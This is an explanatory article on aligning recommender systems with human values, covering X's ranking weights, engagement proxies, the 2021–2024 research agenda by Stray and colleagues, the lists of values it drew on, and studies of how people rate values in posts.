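# Aligning recommender systems with human values: the research agenda and its results

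## What does it mean to align a recommender system with human values?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a search query. Recommenders fill the feeds of social networks, line up the next song or video on streaming services, arrange the front pages of news apps and suggest products in online shops. Early recommenders, the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, looked for patterns across users, such as "people who liked this also liked that". Most large recommenders now use a model to predict what a person would do with each item (click on it, watch it to the end, reply to it), and put the items with the most promising predictions at the top.

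Aligning a recommender system with human values means making it select items that serve what people care about, which may differ from what they click on. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by researchers from universities, technology companies and civil society, follows the field of value-sensitive design in defining values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". That includes a listener's wish to discover new music and a society's interest in accurate news. The topic overlaps with the debate about social media, but people's experience of an app also depends on its layout, its buttons and which posts its moderators delete. The recommender only decides which of the remaining items each person sees, and in what order.

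### How a recommender builds a feed

Large recommenders differ in detail but mostly follow the same steps, which Stray and colleagues describe in simplified form. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough search narrows a pool of perhaps billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. The recommender uses these predictions to compute a ranking score for each item and sorts the items by score. Finally, it applies rules to the whole list, for instance to keep one topic or source from crowding out the rest.

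The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because much of its code is public. According to the description X (2026) released with its code in May, candidates for the "For You" feed come from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a search across everyone else's posts. For the search, one neural network converts the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for every post, and the search returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked accounts and posts containing muted words. A transformer, the type of neural network also used in chatbots, then uses the user's history to estimate how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on a post, from liking and replying to blocking the author and reporting the post.

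The transformer scores each post independently of the other candidates, so any adjustment to the mix of posts has to happen afterwards. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes the rules as of August 2026. Each further post by the same author gets a smaller multiplier, down to a floor of 0.25. Posts from accounts the user does not follow get a multiplier of 0.75, and a separate step moves similar posts apart. A final filter removes deleted posts, spam and gore. Outsiders still cannot inspect all of this. *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (Kumari) reports that X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, on the ground that spammers would use the information.

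### The ranking score

The step from predictions to a score is typically a weighted sum. The formula in the description from X comes to this:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this user will take action i on this post, and wᵢ is the weight the company chooses for that action. Actions that suggest dislike, such as reporting the post, have negative weights.

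An example with invented numbers shows how the weights affect ranking. Suppose a recommender is ranking a neighbour's guide to the new bus timetable and a stranger's angry accusation against the mayor. For each post, the model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, or tap "not interested". A like has a weight of 1 and a tap on "not interested" has a weight of −5. The company is deciding whether to give a reply a weight of 5 or 2.

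| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P("not interested") | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus guide | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.225 | 0.195 |
| Accusation | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.280 | 0.100 |

With the higher reply weight, the accusation scores 0.08 + 5 × 0.06 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.28 and ranks first. With the lower one, the bus guide ranks first by a wide margin, though the predictions are the same. If the other two weights stay fixed, the order changes at a reply weight of 3.9. A better model would estimate the probability of a reply more accurately, but it would not show whether the weight should be above or below 3.9. Whoever sets the weight decides how much a reply is worth relative to a like, perhaps without noticing, and a company that gives every action the same weight has made that decision too.

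In the August 2026 code, Antipov found a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link, against −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of likes or reports, so the readers who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were mistaken. X's developers added a note to the code to explain this. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would barely affect the score. If a user likes one post in 20 and reports one in 25,000 (again, invented rates), likes add 0.025 to the average score and reports subtract a little over 0.009. A weight therefore combines a judgement of how much an action matters with a correction for how rare it is, and the two cannot be separated from the list of weights alone.

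Companies also revise the judgement. Nikita Bier, a former head of product at X, said in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts that win attention by making people angry), because angry people reply. In July, X had therefore multiplied the reply predictor's weight by fifteen for posts by friends. In the invented example, if the neighbour counts as a friend, that boost would raise the bus guide's score from 0.225 to 0.925 and leave the accusation's unchanged. Bier claimed that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, which carries his remarks, reports no such improvement in its writer's own feed. Neither observation is a measurement, but X did change the weight because it disliked what the old one promoted.

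Published weights go out of date quickly. Platforms adjust them often, according to *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's commentary on Twitter's 2023 release. Twitter had already updated the file once by the time the commentary appeared. The August 2026 figures have also changed. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of the code by a user named Mick, the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −53.07 in early November and then to −55.72, while the weight for a like rose to 0.708.

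Value judgements also enter before scoring, when the system selects which posts will be candidates. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a new retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end, along with a ranking model that better predicts viewing time. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* cautions that an outrageous claim or a deliberately suspenseful story can hold attention as well as a useful explanation can.

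### Engagement as a proxy

Likes, replies and viewing time are all called engagement. People use the word loosely, but Stray and colleagues proposed a definition that fits how engineers work. They define engagement as a set of user behaviours that arise in the normal course of using a platform and that someone thinks correlate with value to the user, the platform or other stakeholders (anyone else the recommender affects). Companies pick these behaviours as signs of value, and the definition leaves open how good the signs are.

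It also leaves room for evidence of another kind. A user's answer to a survey question is not engagement, because it does not come from ordinary use, and neither is a paid rater's judgement of an article's quality. Many recommenders add such non-engagement signals to the score, which then has a second part:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ) + Σⱼ vⱼ × sⱼ

Each sⱼ is a signal, such as the credibility of the source, and vⱼ is its weight. Behavioural signals dominate in practice partly because they are so plentiful. A platform can survey only a small fraction of its users and has to pay raters, while every session produces clicks.

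All of these measures, including surveys, are proxies for things that nobody can observe directly. A proxy can track what it is meant to measure for years, then stop doing so once people start to optimise it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The usual example is school test scores, which indicate some of what pupils know until pupils' progress depends on them and teachers begin to teach to the test.

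In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) count clickbait among the earliest recognised cases of a misaligned recommender. Early systems often ranked items by how likely users were to click on them. A click depends partly on the article's quality and partly on its headline's appeal, so when a system ranks a huge pool by click rate, the top items will include many with an exceptional headline and little else. This happens even if no publisher knows how the ranking works. Once publishers do know, they write more such headlines, which widens the gap between click rate and quality.

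Yahoo and Facebook responded by adding dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before coming back, and Facebook also compared clicks with shares. These measures were harder to game. But a new proxy can also diverge from what people value. Moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to quantify. X seems to have had the same problem with replies. Mick reports that the company has begun to label posts that fish for replies, and that a rule described in its code gives such posts no credit for the replies the model predicts, though he could not confirm that the rule is in force. Behaviour can also fail to reflect what people value when nobody is gaming the measure, for reasons such as habit and lack of information.

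### How companies test a change

A company that wants to try a new weight or a new signal usually starts with recorded data and then runs an A/B test. It assigns a small group of users at random to the new version and compares them with users who keep the old one. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in every other respect, so a difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the change. If the result looks good, the company extends the new version to more and more users, often keeping a "holdback" group on the old version so that the comparison can continue.

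Stray and colleagues illustrate this process with an imaginary news service that wants to show readers a wider range of political views. Its team first needs a measure of diversity. It might ask human raters whether sets of articles include constructive contributions from several perspectives, then train a model on their answers. If the A/B test finds that diversity rises and engagement falls, the company's teams have to negotiate over whether the gain justifies the loss. If they go ahead with the change, they may set a guardrail, a numerical limit on how far any later change may reduce diversity, so that another team does not accidentally undo the improvement.

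Random assignment in an A/B test provides strong evidence about causes, but it doesn't protect against Goodhart's law, because the test compares the two versions only on measures the company has chosen. A test that counted clicks, for example, would have favoured clickbait.

### Whose values?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act on the intentions or values of those it serves. Research on it often starts with the simple case of a system that acts for one party, the "principal". A personal assistant that books travel for its owner roughly fits this case. It may still fail because the owner cannot spell out every wish in advance, but it is clear whose wishes count.

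A recommender acts on behalf of more than one party, so Stray and colleagues in 2021 defined the recommender alignment problem as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. In the example of the two posts, suppose the company knew for certain that a particular reader would enjoy the accusation against the mayor more than the bus guide, and would still say so a month later. A system that served only this reader would rank the accusation first. But the mayor also has an interest, perhaps without having an account, and so do the town's other residents if the accusation is false. The neighbour who wrote the guide wants people to see it, and the company wants the reader to come back tomorrow.

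Such conflicts also arise outside politics. A music service has to satisfy both listeners and musicians, or one group will leave. Driving directions that suit each driver can fill a quiet street with traffic, harming residents who don't use the app. Users also care about what other users see, which is why they flag misinformation they have already recognised themselves.

The designers' goals belong on the list, even though critics of recommenders most often complain about commercial goals, because a recommender that was of no use to its operator would not run for long. Operators include public broadcasters and newspapers as well as companies that sell advertising. A platform's wish for revenue therefore does not by itself make its recommender misaligned under this definition. That wish is one consideration among several, and the definition has no rule for weighing them. Stray and colleagues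 say they do not try to rank the values. They argue that no single definition of value would suit every recommender, because people disagree politically and what is valuable depends so much on context. Instead, they look for ways to give the people concerned some control over what a recommender recommends.

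## What did the research agenda of 2021 to 2024 propose?

Part of the agenda grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members compare causes by how much good an extra year of work or an extra dollar would do. In May 2019, Vendrov and Nixon proposed aligning recommenders as such a cause in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a post on the movement's online forum. They expected the work to help with aligning artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI as capable as people at most tasks. Both problems require a machine to learn from human feedback what people value, and a recommender lets researchers try their ideas on millions of users.

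They also saw a direct benefit in better recommendations. They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on services such as Facebook and YouTube, or 100 million years every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the annual gain would equal a million years of life in full health. Vendrov wrote that he had very low confidence that these numbers meant anything. In October 2021, after a commenter challenged their evidence, the two added a note conceding that the case for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", though they thought their main argument still held.

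Vendrov and Nixon thought companies had not already built better recommenders because the research was too risky for any one firm and competitors could copy the results. They expected large investments to follow once somebody had shown that aligned recommenders were practical and profitable. They guessed that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could bring that demonstration forward by three years. An engineer on Netflix's recommender replied beneath the post that "aligned" had no clear meaning to someone doing the job. Without a way to measure alignment, the engineer could not tell whether Netflix was making progress.

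Jonathan Stray, then at Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, looked for such measures in public policy. Governments already track well-being by, for example, asking people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. His paper *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020) proposed that a company choose a measure of this kind together with the community it affects, judge its product teams by it, and build it into the algorithm where possible. The company should then check what happens to people and publish what it finds. Stray showed that Facebook and YouTube had each done part of this, but he found no record that either had consulted the users it meant to benefit, and neither had published an evaluation. He did not think better settings for individual users would be enough, because most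 people never change the defaults and choices that suit each person can still add up to a bad result for a town.

Also in 2020, Stray, his colleague Steven Adler and the AI alignment researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented the first version of *What are you optimizing for?* at a workshop on participatory machine learning. The 2021 version adds two authors, Vendrov and Nixon. According to a footnote, their employer had decided to withhold their names from previous versions. The footnote doesn't name the employer or give its reason. The argument hardly changed between the two versions. The most visible addition is a remark that many problems with recommenders are less severe when users state what they want, as they do in a search engine or an online shop.

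### Values engineering

In the 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues looked at how companies had already modified recommenders to serve some value. They repeatedly found the same method, which they called values engineering and divided into three phases: identification, operationalisation and adjustment.

In the case of clickbait, identification begins when a company's staff notice that users keep opening misleading videos and leaving after a few seconds. They settle on the concept of "clickbait" and define it. Operationalisation means finding a procedure that recognises clickbait among millions of items. Simple formulas based on dwell time or shares missed much of it, so Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained classifiers, models that sort items into categories, on examples that people had labelled as clickbait or not. Stray and colleagues report that recommenders with trained classifiers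 do better than those with formulas alone, which they attribute to more human feedback and a more flexible model.

In the adjustment phase, engineers use the classifier to change what people see. They can add "less clickbait" to the recommender's training objectives. They can track the share of clickbait in the feed and favour product changes that lower it. They can also remove flagged items or move them down while the feed is loading.

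Companies have applied the method beyond clickbait. Twitter tested a model that detects "toxic" language, built by Google's Jigsaw unit, and the *New York Times* used the same model to sort readers' comments before a person reviewed them. Spotify defined a playlist as fair if it contained artists at different levels of popularity. How well the method works depends on the concept. Language classifiers can misread remarks in ways that disadvantage people by race or gender. Misinformation is even harder to classify, because checking a video may require finding someone who was there. Platforms therefore mostly classify websites, accounts and near-copies of items that fact-checkers have already debunked.

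Stray and colleagues' main complaint is that values engineering is reactive. Companies deal with problems one at a time, often once they are already widespread, and each round of user research, labelling and training takes months if not years. That is too slow to keep up with billions of people in millions of communities. The choice of problems is also skewed, because companies work only on those their designers notice. Engineers come across clickbait themselves, but a problem confined to a language none of them speaks could go unnoticed for years. Designers' own moral views also influence what they count as a problem. Stray and colleagues give no example of a problem that companies missed for these reasons, so this part of the diagnosis is plausible but still needs evidence.

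### Four directions

The 2021 paper uses ideas from AI alignment research to suggest how recommenders could learn values more directly from the people they affect. It outlines four directions, but none in enough detail to implement.

Better measures of alignment would let a company see whether people are doing well, instead of waiting for a scandal. Well-being surveys combine feelings ("I am tired"), facts people report about themselves ("I went to work today") and statistics such as the unemployment rate. Nobody had worked out which of these measures suit a music service and which suit a news app. Stray and colleagues thought that standard tests for each type of recommender would speed up progress.

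A second proposal was participation, in which users would help design a recommender, have more say in its routine operation, and have a good way to raise new problems. The hard part is deciding who the stakeholders are, how to involve them, and what to do when their demands conflict. The paper's main example is a food-donation service whose drivers, donors and recipients helped design the matching algorithm.

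Interactive value learning would replace one-way observation of users with something closer to a conversation. The recommenders with the most troubling side effects tend to have passive interfaces, such as endless feeds and autoplay, that let users express very little. Stray and colleagues point to techniques from alignment research, such as inverse reward design and active reward learning. In inverse reward design, the machine treats the objective an engineer wrote as evidence of what the engineer wanted, rather than taking it literally. In active reward learning, the machine picks the questions whose answers will teach it most about a person's preferences.

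Getting people to take part in such a conversation may be the harder problem. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, participants who ran recommenders said at a September 2020 workshop that only 1% or 2% of their users adjusted a control. Poor design may explain some of this, since users often can't tell what a button like "see less often" will do. But even if ten times as many people used the controls, most users would still get the default feed.

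The last direction is to rely on users' informed, deliberative judgement. Many people say they watch more television than they think is good for them, and a recommender that learns only from viewing cannot detect this. A platform could instead show users a summary of the past month's recommendations, give them time to reflect, and ask how well those recommendations matched their goals. Vendrov and Nixon had suggested a similar approach in 2019, in which users would set the mix of politics, sport and education they wanted.

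A sceptical commenter on their post described three ways this could go wrong. A company can collect only so many considered judgements, so a model has to predict the rest, and its predictions may be disastrously wrong for content unlike anything in its training data. The people who answer may not be typical, so the resulting feed may not suit everyone else. Or people may judge badly on reflection, cut out all the "unvirtuous fun", and then stop using the service because it has become dull. The first two are problems of data and modelling, which more research might reduce. The third is a disagreement about whether people's reflective judgements deserve more weight than what they choose when tired. The 2021 paper supports its case for reflection only with a brief appeal to converging arguments in philosophy, bioethics and AI alignment.

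### The 2022 synthesis and its seven steps

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* appeared as a preprint in 2022 with 21 authors and in a journal in 2024 with 22. Stray, by then at the University of California, Berkeley, led the project. His co-authors included staff from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, along with computer scientists, psychiatrists, researchers at a law institute and people from civil-society groups. The paper lists values, describes how companies build a value into a product, and surveys designs and policies that might help.

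Stray and colleagues argued in the preprint that a recommender has to have an objective, and that a list of harms doesn't supply one. For example, a rule against false news doesn't determine which of the thousands of true stories a reader should see. They were answering people who had asked why they wrote about values when harms seemed more urgent.

The most practical part of the synthesis is a seven-step account of a product change. Stray and colleagues illustrate it with the imaginary news service that wants its readers to see a wider range of political views. The plan assumes that readers see too little variety and that more would make them more tolerant. The evidence on both points is mixed, so the team starts by researching unintended consequences. It studies earlier attempts, including those that failed, and tests whether its readers reject unfamiliar views and become more fixed in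 their own. Next it develops a metric, using the raters and the trained model described earlier. Product teams usually choose the metric themselves, though some have tried involving outsiders.

The team then considers different product designs. It could place articles from other viewpoints beneath each story, or it could change the ranking. Changing the ranking is awkward to implement if the recommender scores items one at a time, because diversity requires scoring entire lists. That is more complicated and takes more computation, so the team may need a faster algorithm. The A/B tests and the negotiation described earlier make up the fifth step, "evaluate and advocate", and guardrails are the sixth.

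Finally, the team monitors the system's outputs, checking that the feed is still diverse and that the model still agrees with human raters. It also monitors outcomes, checking whether readers have become more tolerant, for instance by surveying affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The company should also keep asking whether its goal is still worth pursuing.

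Much of this is values engineering with better safeguards. The early research and the later monitoring should catch some cases in which one fix creates a new problem. But the account begins after somebody has decided which value to promote, so it does nothing about the complaint that designers choose the problems. The authors acknowledge the gap and put it first among their eight open problems:

1. No widely agreed process exists for letting stakeholders help decide which values to prioritise, how to measure them and how to resolve conflicts.
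2. Many values are hard to measure, and measures from social science may need reworking before they suit a news feed or an advertising system.
3. Since few people adjust settings, designers need controls that collect feedback in ordinary use, such as a "respect" button beside a post.
4. Behaviour on a platform may reveal little about outcomes such as well-being, so companies have to ask people directly, yet there is almost no public research on models that predict survey answers.
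5. Most algorithms optimise for immediate responses, although the effects that matter may take months or years to appear.
6. It is very difficult to establish what recommenders do to people, for example whether social media causes depression or depressed people use it more.
7. Many important questions require a platform's private data or experiments on its users, but concerns about privacy, security, intellectual property and cost obstruct joint research.
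8. Lawmakers and engineers lack a common vocabulary, so that a European law requires platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of systems with hundreds of interacting components.

### What did company co-authors contribute, and what may they have kept out?

The journal version has 22 authors, of whom eight worked for Meta, Google, Spotify or Adobe and two for the BBC. One author, Spandana Singh, moved from the think tank New America to Meta between the release of the preprint and the journal publication.

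Stray and colleagues say that little public documentation exists of how companies build values into large recommenders, and that they relied heavily on their own experience at several platforms. That experience gave them knowledge that outsiders could hardly have obtained, so they could describe a process they knew was possible inside a company. An academic designing an ideal process might have left out the negotiation over falling metrics, which can decide whether a company keeps a change.

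The same approach limits what the agenda covers. The seven steps tell employees how to carry out a decision but, the authors say, do not explain what people outside the company should do. None of the eight open problems concerns whether a company should give up a product or a way of making money, though Stray had allowed in his sole-authored 2020 article that some situations might require this. The omission could reflect the synthesis's stated focus on techniques that companies can use now or soon, and there is no evidence that company staff asked for the omission. The names withheld from *What are you optimizing for?* do show that an employer could control whether its staff appeared publicly as authors, though the paper's wording barely changed once they were named.

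There is better evidence that company ties did not prevent criticism. The synthesis, whose authors include four Meta employees, reports that optimising for engagement can favour divisive content, and that several lines of evidence link this to growing polarisation. Stray's 2020 article faults Facebook and YouTube for not publishing results, and discloses that Facebook and Google donate to Partnership on AI, his employer at the time.

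A company's influence may lie more in which questions seem important. *Project HERMES*, an account of workshops on recommenders by the Slovak research institute KInIT, reports that business staff emphasised organisational goals and efficiency, while outsiders emphasised well-being and effects on society. Developers were drawn to values they could measure, such as accuracy. These people did not write the synthesis, and of the 29 participants who stated their background at the workshop that helped to compile its list of values, only eight came from industry. Still, one would expect a group with so much experience of building recommenders to produce a detailed procedure for changing a metric and leave unsolved the problem of who should choose it.

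## Which values should a recommender serve, and what do the lists leave out?

The seven-step procedure in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* starts once a team has picked a value to promote. Stray and colleagues also provide a list of values to choose from. The 2022 preprint has 31, each with an interpretation, a possible measure and an example of a design that might promote it. The journal version's main list has 32 because it adds "entertainment", but its detailed table omits that value and has only 31.

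### How the list was made

Stray and colleagues started with four existing compilations: a survey of policy documents on AI ethics, a BBC study of what young people value, a collection of well-being measures relevant to AI, and a procedure for designing systems ethically. The last two came from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The team then added virtues from the philosopher Shannon Vallor's work, feminist care ethics, which emphasises people's responsibilities to particular others, and African philosophical traditions that stress the bonds between people. They also added a few items on their own judgement to cover known problems such as polarisation.

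Next, Partnership on AI surveyed about 40 people from its member organisations. Each chose a type of recommender, such as a social network or a news aggregator, and rated how important each value was for it. The same people discussed the list in small groups at a workshop. According to the journal version, the authors then collected every value mentioned in the workshop transcripts, the literature participants recommended and a short follow-up survey, and merged and edited this list over several rounds. The final table leaves out the importance ratings.

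Almost all the workshop participants were based in the United States. Stray and colleagues anticipated this bias and say it is why they included Vallor's virtues, care ethics and African philosophy. That was better than ignoring the problem, but the additions came from books rather than from people who could object to how their ideas were used. For example, the row for "care, compassion, empathy" cites the idea from Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy, that a person is a person through others. The suggested measure is the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire from autism research with statements such as "I find it easy to put myself in somebody else's shoes". It measures a trait of one individual, whereas the Ubuntu idea is about relationships.

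Who took part may also have affected which values seemed relevant. Progress, labour, duty, environmental sustainability and tradition did not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms, either at the workshop or in the literature, but the authors kept them and noted that their importance varies considerably between cultures. A group from other countries might have ranked tradition near the top.

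Four rows of the table, slightly condensed, show how much the entries differ:

| Value | Interpretation for recommenders | Example indicator | Example design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Users can revise their preferences, customise recommendations and ask for new ones. They can also control how the platform shares what they create. | Agreement with "I feel in control of my news feed"; a scale of how far people feel that others control their lives | Recommender controls |
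| Mental health | The platform helps users protect and improve their mental health, and does not encourage unhealthy types or amounts of use. | The Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale; the Positive Mental Health Scale | "Take a break" notifications; screen-time limits; a way to report harassment or bullying |
| Tradition, history | Groups preserve their heritage, including the practices, symbols and beliefs that represent their shared experience. | Percentage of locally produced content | Promotion of cultural events |
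| Progress | People can freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development. | The UN Human Development Index | None known to the authors |

"Progress" is the only row without a design, and its indicator, the Human Development Index, would not help test one. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and income for a whole country, so an A/B test on a small group of users could not detectably change it. The indicator for tradition, the number of locally produced items, is easy to count but measures tradition poorly, because it would include a local celebrity quiz and exclude a folk song that emigrants recorded abroad.

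Many of the example designs do not involve choosing or ordering items. Break reminders, appeals against the removal of a post and LinkedIn's "celebrate" button may be good ideas, but a company could adopt all of them without changing its ranking score. The row for labour is also narrow. Its example design is to recommend jobs that users would want, while the interests of musicians and video-makers whose work fills the feed come under fairness.

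### Lists made for other purposes

The BBC researchers compiled their list to help the broadcaster's staff design products for young audiences. Kerlin (2021), also a co-author of the synthesis, describes how they reviewed more than 100 academic papers, held 20 in-depth interviews, five focus groups and seven workshops, and collected over 500 survey responses. They arrived at 14 values, among them "achieving goals", "belonging to a group", "having autonomy" and "receiving recognition". A design team could ask its audience to rank cards showing the values, then generate ideas from prompts such as how to provide "authentic sources of inspiration". BBC R&D's *Values not eyeballs* (2021) proposed assessing products by their contribution to well-being, not by audience numbers alone.

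The BBC work describes how people's priorities change, which the synthesis's table does not. According to Kerlin, people rank their values differently at different stages of life and after particular events, and someone whose health or safety is in danger puts it first until it is restored. A recommender that asked users about their values only once would therefore gradually stop matching their priorities.

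Almost all 14 values, however, concern the user's own life. None covers the accuracy of news, fair treatment of musicians or effects on people who don't use the service, which is unsurprising since the research was about what mattered in the participants' own lives. BBC R&D also call the values fundamental to people of any age. Their *Human Values Research* (2021) describes a validation phase with university partners, focus groups on wording and further surveys, but by Kerlin's account this phase too involved only people aged 16 to 34.

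The IEEE's well-being standard deals with assessment. Schiff and Ayesh (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, describe it as one of the first international standards on the social and ethical implications of AI. It offers organisations that design, deploy or buy AI systems guidance on how to consider well-being throughout a system's life. A music service that followed this guidance might learn whether its listeners were doing better or worse, but it would still have to work out whether its recommendations had caused the change and what to recommend instead.

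Psychologists list values in order to explain why people act as they do, which is a different aim again. The best-known list is by Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz (2022) identifies ten basic values that he thinks are likely to be universal, because they help people meet their biological needs, coordinate with each other and keep their groups going. He arranges them in a circle, in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), benevolence and universalism.

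Values next to each other on the circle are compatible, and values on opposite sides conflict. Two dimensions summarise the pattern. One runs from openness to change (including self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (including security, conformity and tradition). Someone who moves abroad for the excitement, for example, gives up some security. The other runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence, or concern for other people's welfare (benevolence and universalism). Schwartz adds that people do pursue opposed values, but through different acts at different times. A feed can likewise contain both a boast about a promotion and an appeal for volunteers, but it must rank one above the other.

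According to the European Social Survey (2023), survey researchers wanted such a theory because most studies had asked about attitudes in separate areas such as religion, politics and work, which gave a piecemeal picture of people's values. Surveys in 82 countries have since provided evidence for the theory. They also show that individuals rank the values substantially differently, although the average ranking is similar in most societies.

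It is less certain that the ten values are distinct. In *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, Knoppen (2009) notes that initial factor analyses found low discriminant validity, meaning that people's answers about different values were too similar to separate cleanly. Knoppen suspected that the values themselves were not the cause. Schwartz, Vecchione, Davidov and colleagues later divided the circle into 19 narrower values. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012), they report that their analyses distinguished all 19 and largely supported the predicted order around the circle.

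### Ends, means and overlaps

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their table of values mixes things that matter in themselves with things that matter because of what they lead to. They say that privacy, agency, control, transparency, accessibility and accountability derive much of their importance from more basic principles, such as respect for autonomy and justice. But the table doesn't separate them, and one row, "agency, autonomy, efficacy", combines a basic principle with a means of achieving it.

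This causes problems when a company starts to measure values. The suggested indicator for control is agreement with the statement "I feel in control of my news feed". But Stray and colleagues cite research in which placebo controls, which do nothing, made users more satisfied, and other research in which users failed to notice large effects of working controls. A company that optimised the indicator could therefore install a fake control and remove a real one. It would need to remember why it wanted users to have control to notice the mistake.

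The values also overlap. One definition given for mental health calls it "a state of well-being", and well-being has its own row, where it is described as encompassing many of the other values. If a company judged each change to its recommender by counting the values it served, recommending a friendly local choir could count under well-being, mental health, connection and community. Correcting a dangerous rumour might count only under accuracy and safety. The choir would score higher because the list has more names for the good it does. In the journal version, 11 of the 32 values come under the theme of well-being and only one under safety.

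Nobody has to use the list this way, and the authors did not intend it. They write that a comprehensive list is probably impossible, that they were not looking for universally applicable values, and that they do not try to rank the ones they chose. They wanted to offer a shared language for discussions already taking place in companies, universities and government. That aim is a fair reply to the complaint that the list sets no priorities, but a weaker one to complaints about overlaps and omissions, since a vocabulary also affects which subjects people find easy to raise.

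*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a set of values for ranking should include information about which values conflict, because moving some posts up moves others down. It criticises Alexandria, a library of values for ranking posts, for lacking this information. The same criticism applies to the synthesis, which discusses several conflicts in its text, such as the one between free expression and safety, but has no column for them in its table.

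Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also prefer a small set of values to a long list like that of an earlier project, which collected more than 200,000 values, rights and duties. They want the set to cover the main ways in which values differ, so that most specific values are versions of something in it, and they use Schwartz's 19 values for this purpose. This seems to work better for personal motives than for the duties of an institution. Unlike caring and achievement, accountability and factual accuracy have no obvious place on Schwartz's circle, yet a news recommender can hardly do without a policy on either.

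### A user with an eating disorder

Stray and colleagues raise a hard case. Suppose a user asks to see dieting videos, but the platform can infer that the user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people with the disorder. Should the recommender show the videos?

Of the values in the table, control and liberty are reasons to show the videos. The authors take liberty to mean that people can pursue their own good in their own way. Mental health is a reason to withhold the videos. So is well-being, though less clearly than one might expect, because the authors describe it as including passing pleasure as well as lasting satisfaction. Privacy is a reason not to make the inference at all, even though early information might help the user.

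The table also suggests what to measure. Imagine that a platform flags 1,000 users for a suspected eating disorder and shows a random half of them fewer dieting videos. After three months, this half scores three points higher than the other half on a mental health scale, but the proportion who feel in control of their feed is ten percentage points lower. Clinicians then find that 200 of the 1,000 never had an eating disorder. A real platform would want to measure all of this, but the table has no rule for weighing the gain in mental health against the loss of control, or for deciding how many people the platform may wrongly flag.

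It also leaves open whether a request prompted by an illness expresses the user's autonomy, which has to be settled before the values can be weighed. If such a request does not express autonomy, respect for autonomy may be a reason to withhold the videos, and the conflict with well-being largely disappears. People who believe that adults have a right to make harmful choices will reject this argument, and they can cite the table's description of liberty.

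Schwartz's theory doesn't settle the case either. Under his theory, the case would probably count as a conflict between self-direction and security, which are on opposite sides of one of his two dimensions. That opposition explains why such conflicts are common, but not how to resolve them. The platform could ask the user which value matters more, but someone who puts health first in a questionnaire may still ask for the videos that evening. Stray and colleagues ask whether it is "reasonable or even obligatory" to override the user's request, but they don't answer the question.

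### Do people see the same values in a post?

A company that decided to promote caring, for example, would still need to recognise it in individual posts. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people agree on which values a post expresses. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans, chose a sample that a language model had judged likely to express a wide range of values, and had 1,079 other Americans rate 5,211 of the posts. After some training, each person rated 30 posts for Schwartz's 19 values on a scale from 0 to 6. The typical post had six raters.

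One post read "Not all disabilities are visible!" All the raters agreed that it strongly expressed concern for everyone's welfare and did not express tradition. They disagreed about humility. Some saw a reminder to be humble when judging other people, while others saw little humility in the post.

To measure agreement, Epstein and colleagues compared the order in which two raters ranked the 19 values for the same post. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They also compared people's ratings with those of a language model, GPT-4o, in several versions:

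| An individual's ratings compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another individual | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on the posts that people agreed about most | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

These correlations are low, but they exaggerate the disagreement. If one rater sees only caring in a post and another sees only tolerance, they agree that the other 17 values are absent, yet their correlation is slightly below zero. If neither rater sees any values, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the researchers leave the pair out. Epstein and colleagues therefore call the measure extremely conservative and use it only to compare one method with another. The rating procedure may have lowered agreement further. Raters first selected broad categories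 and then judged only the narrower values within them, so one early difference could affect several values.

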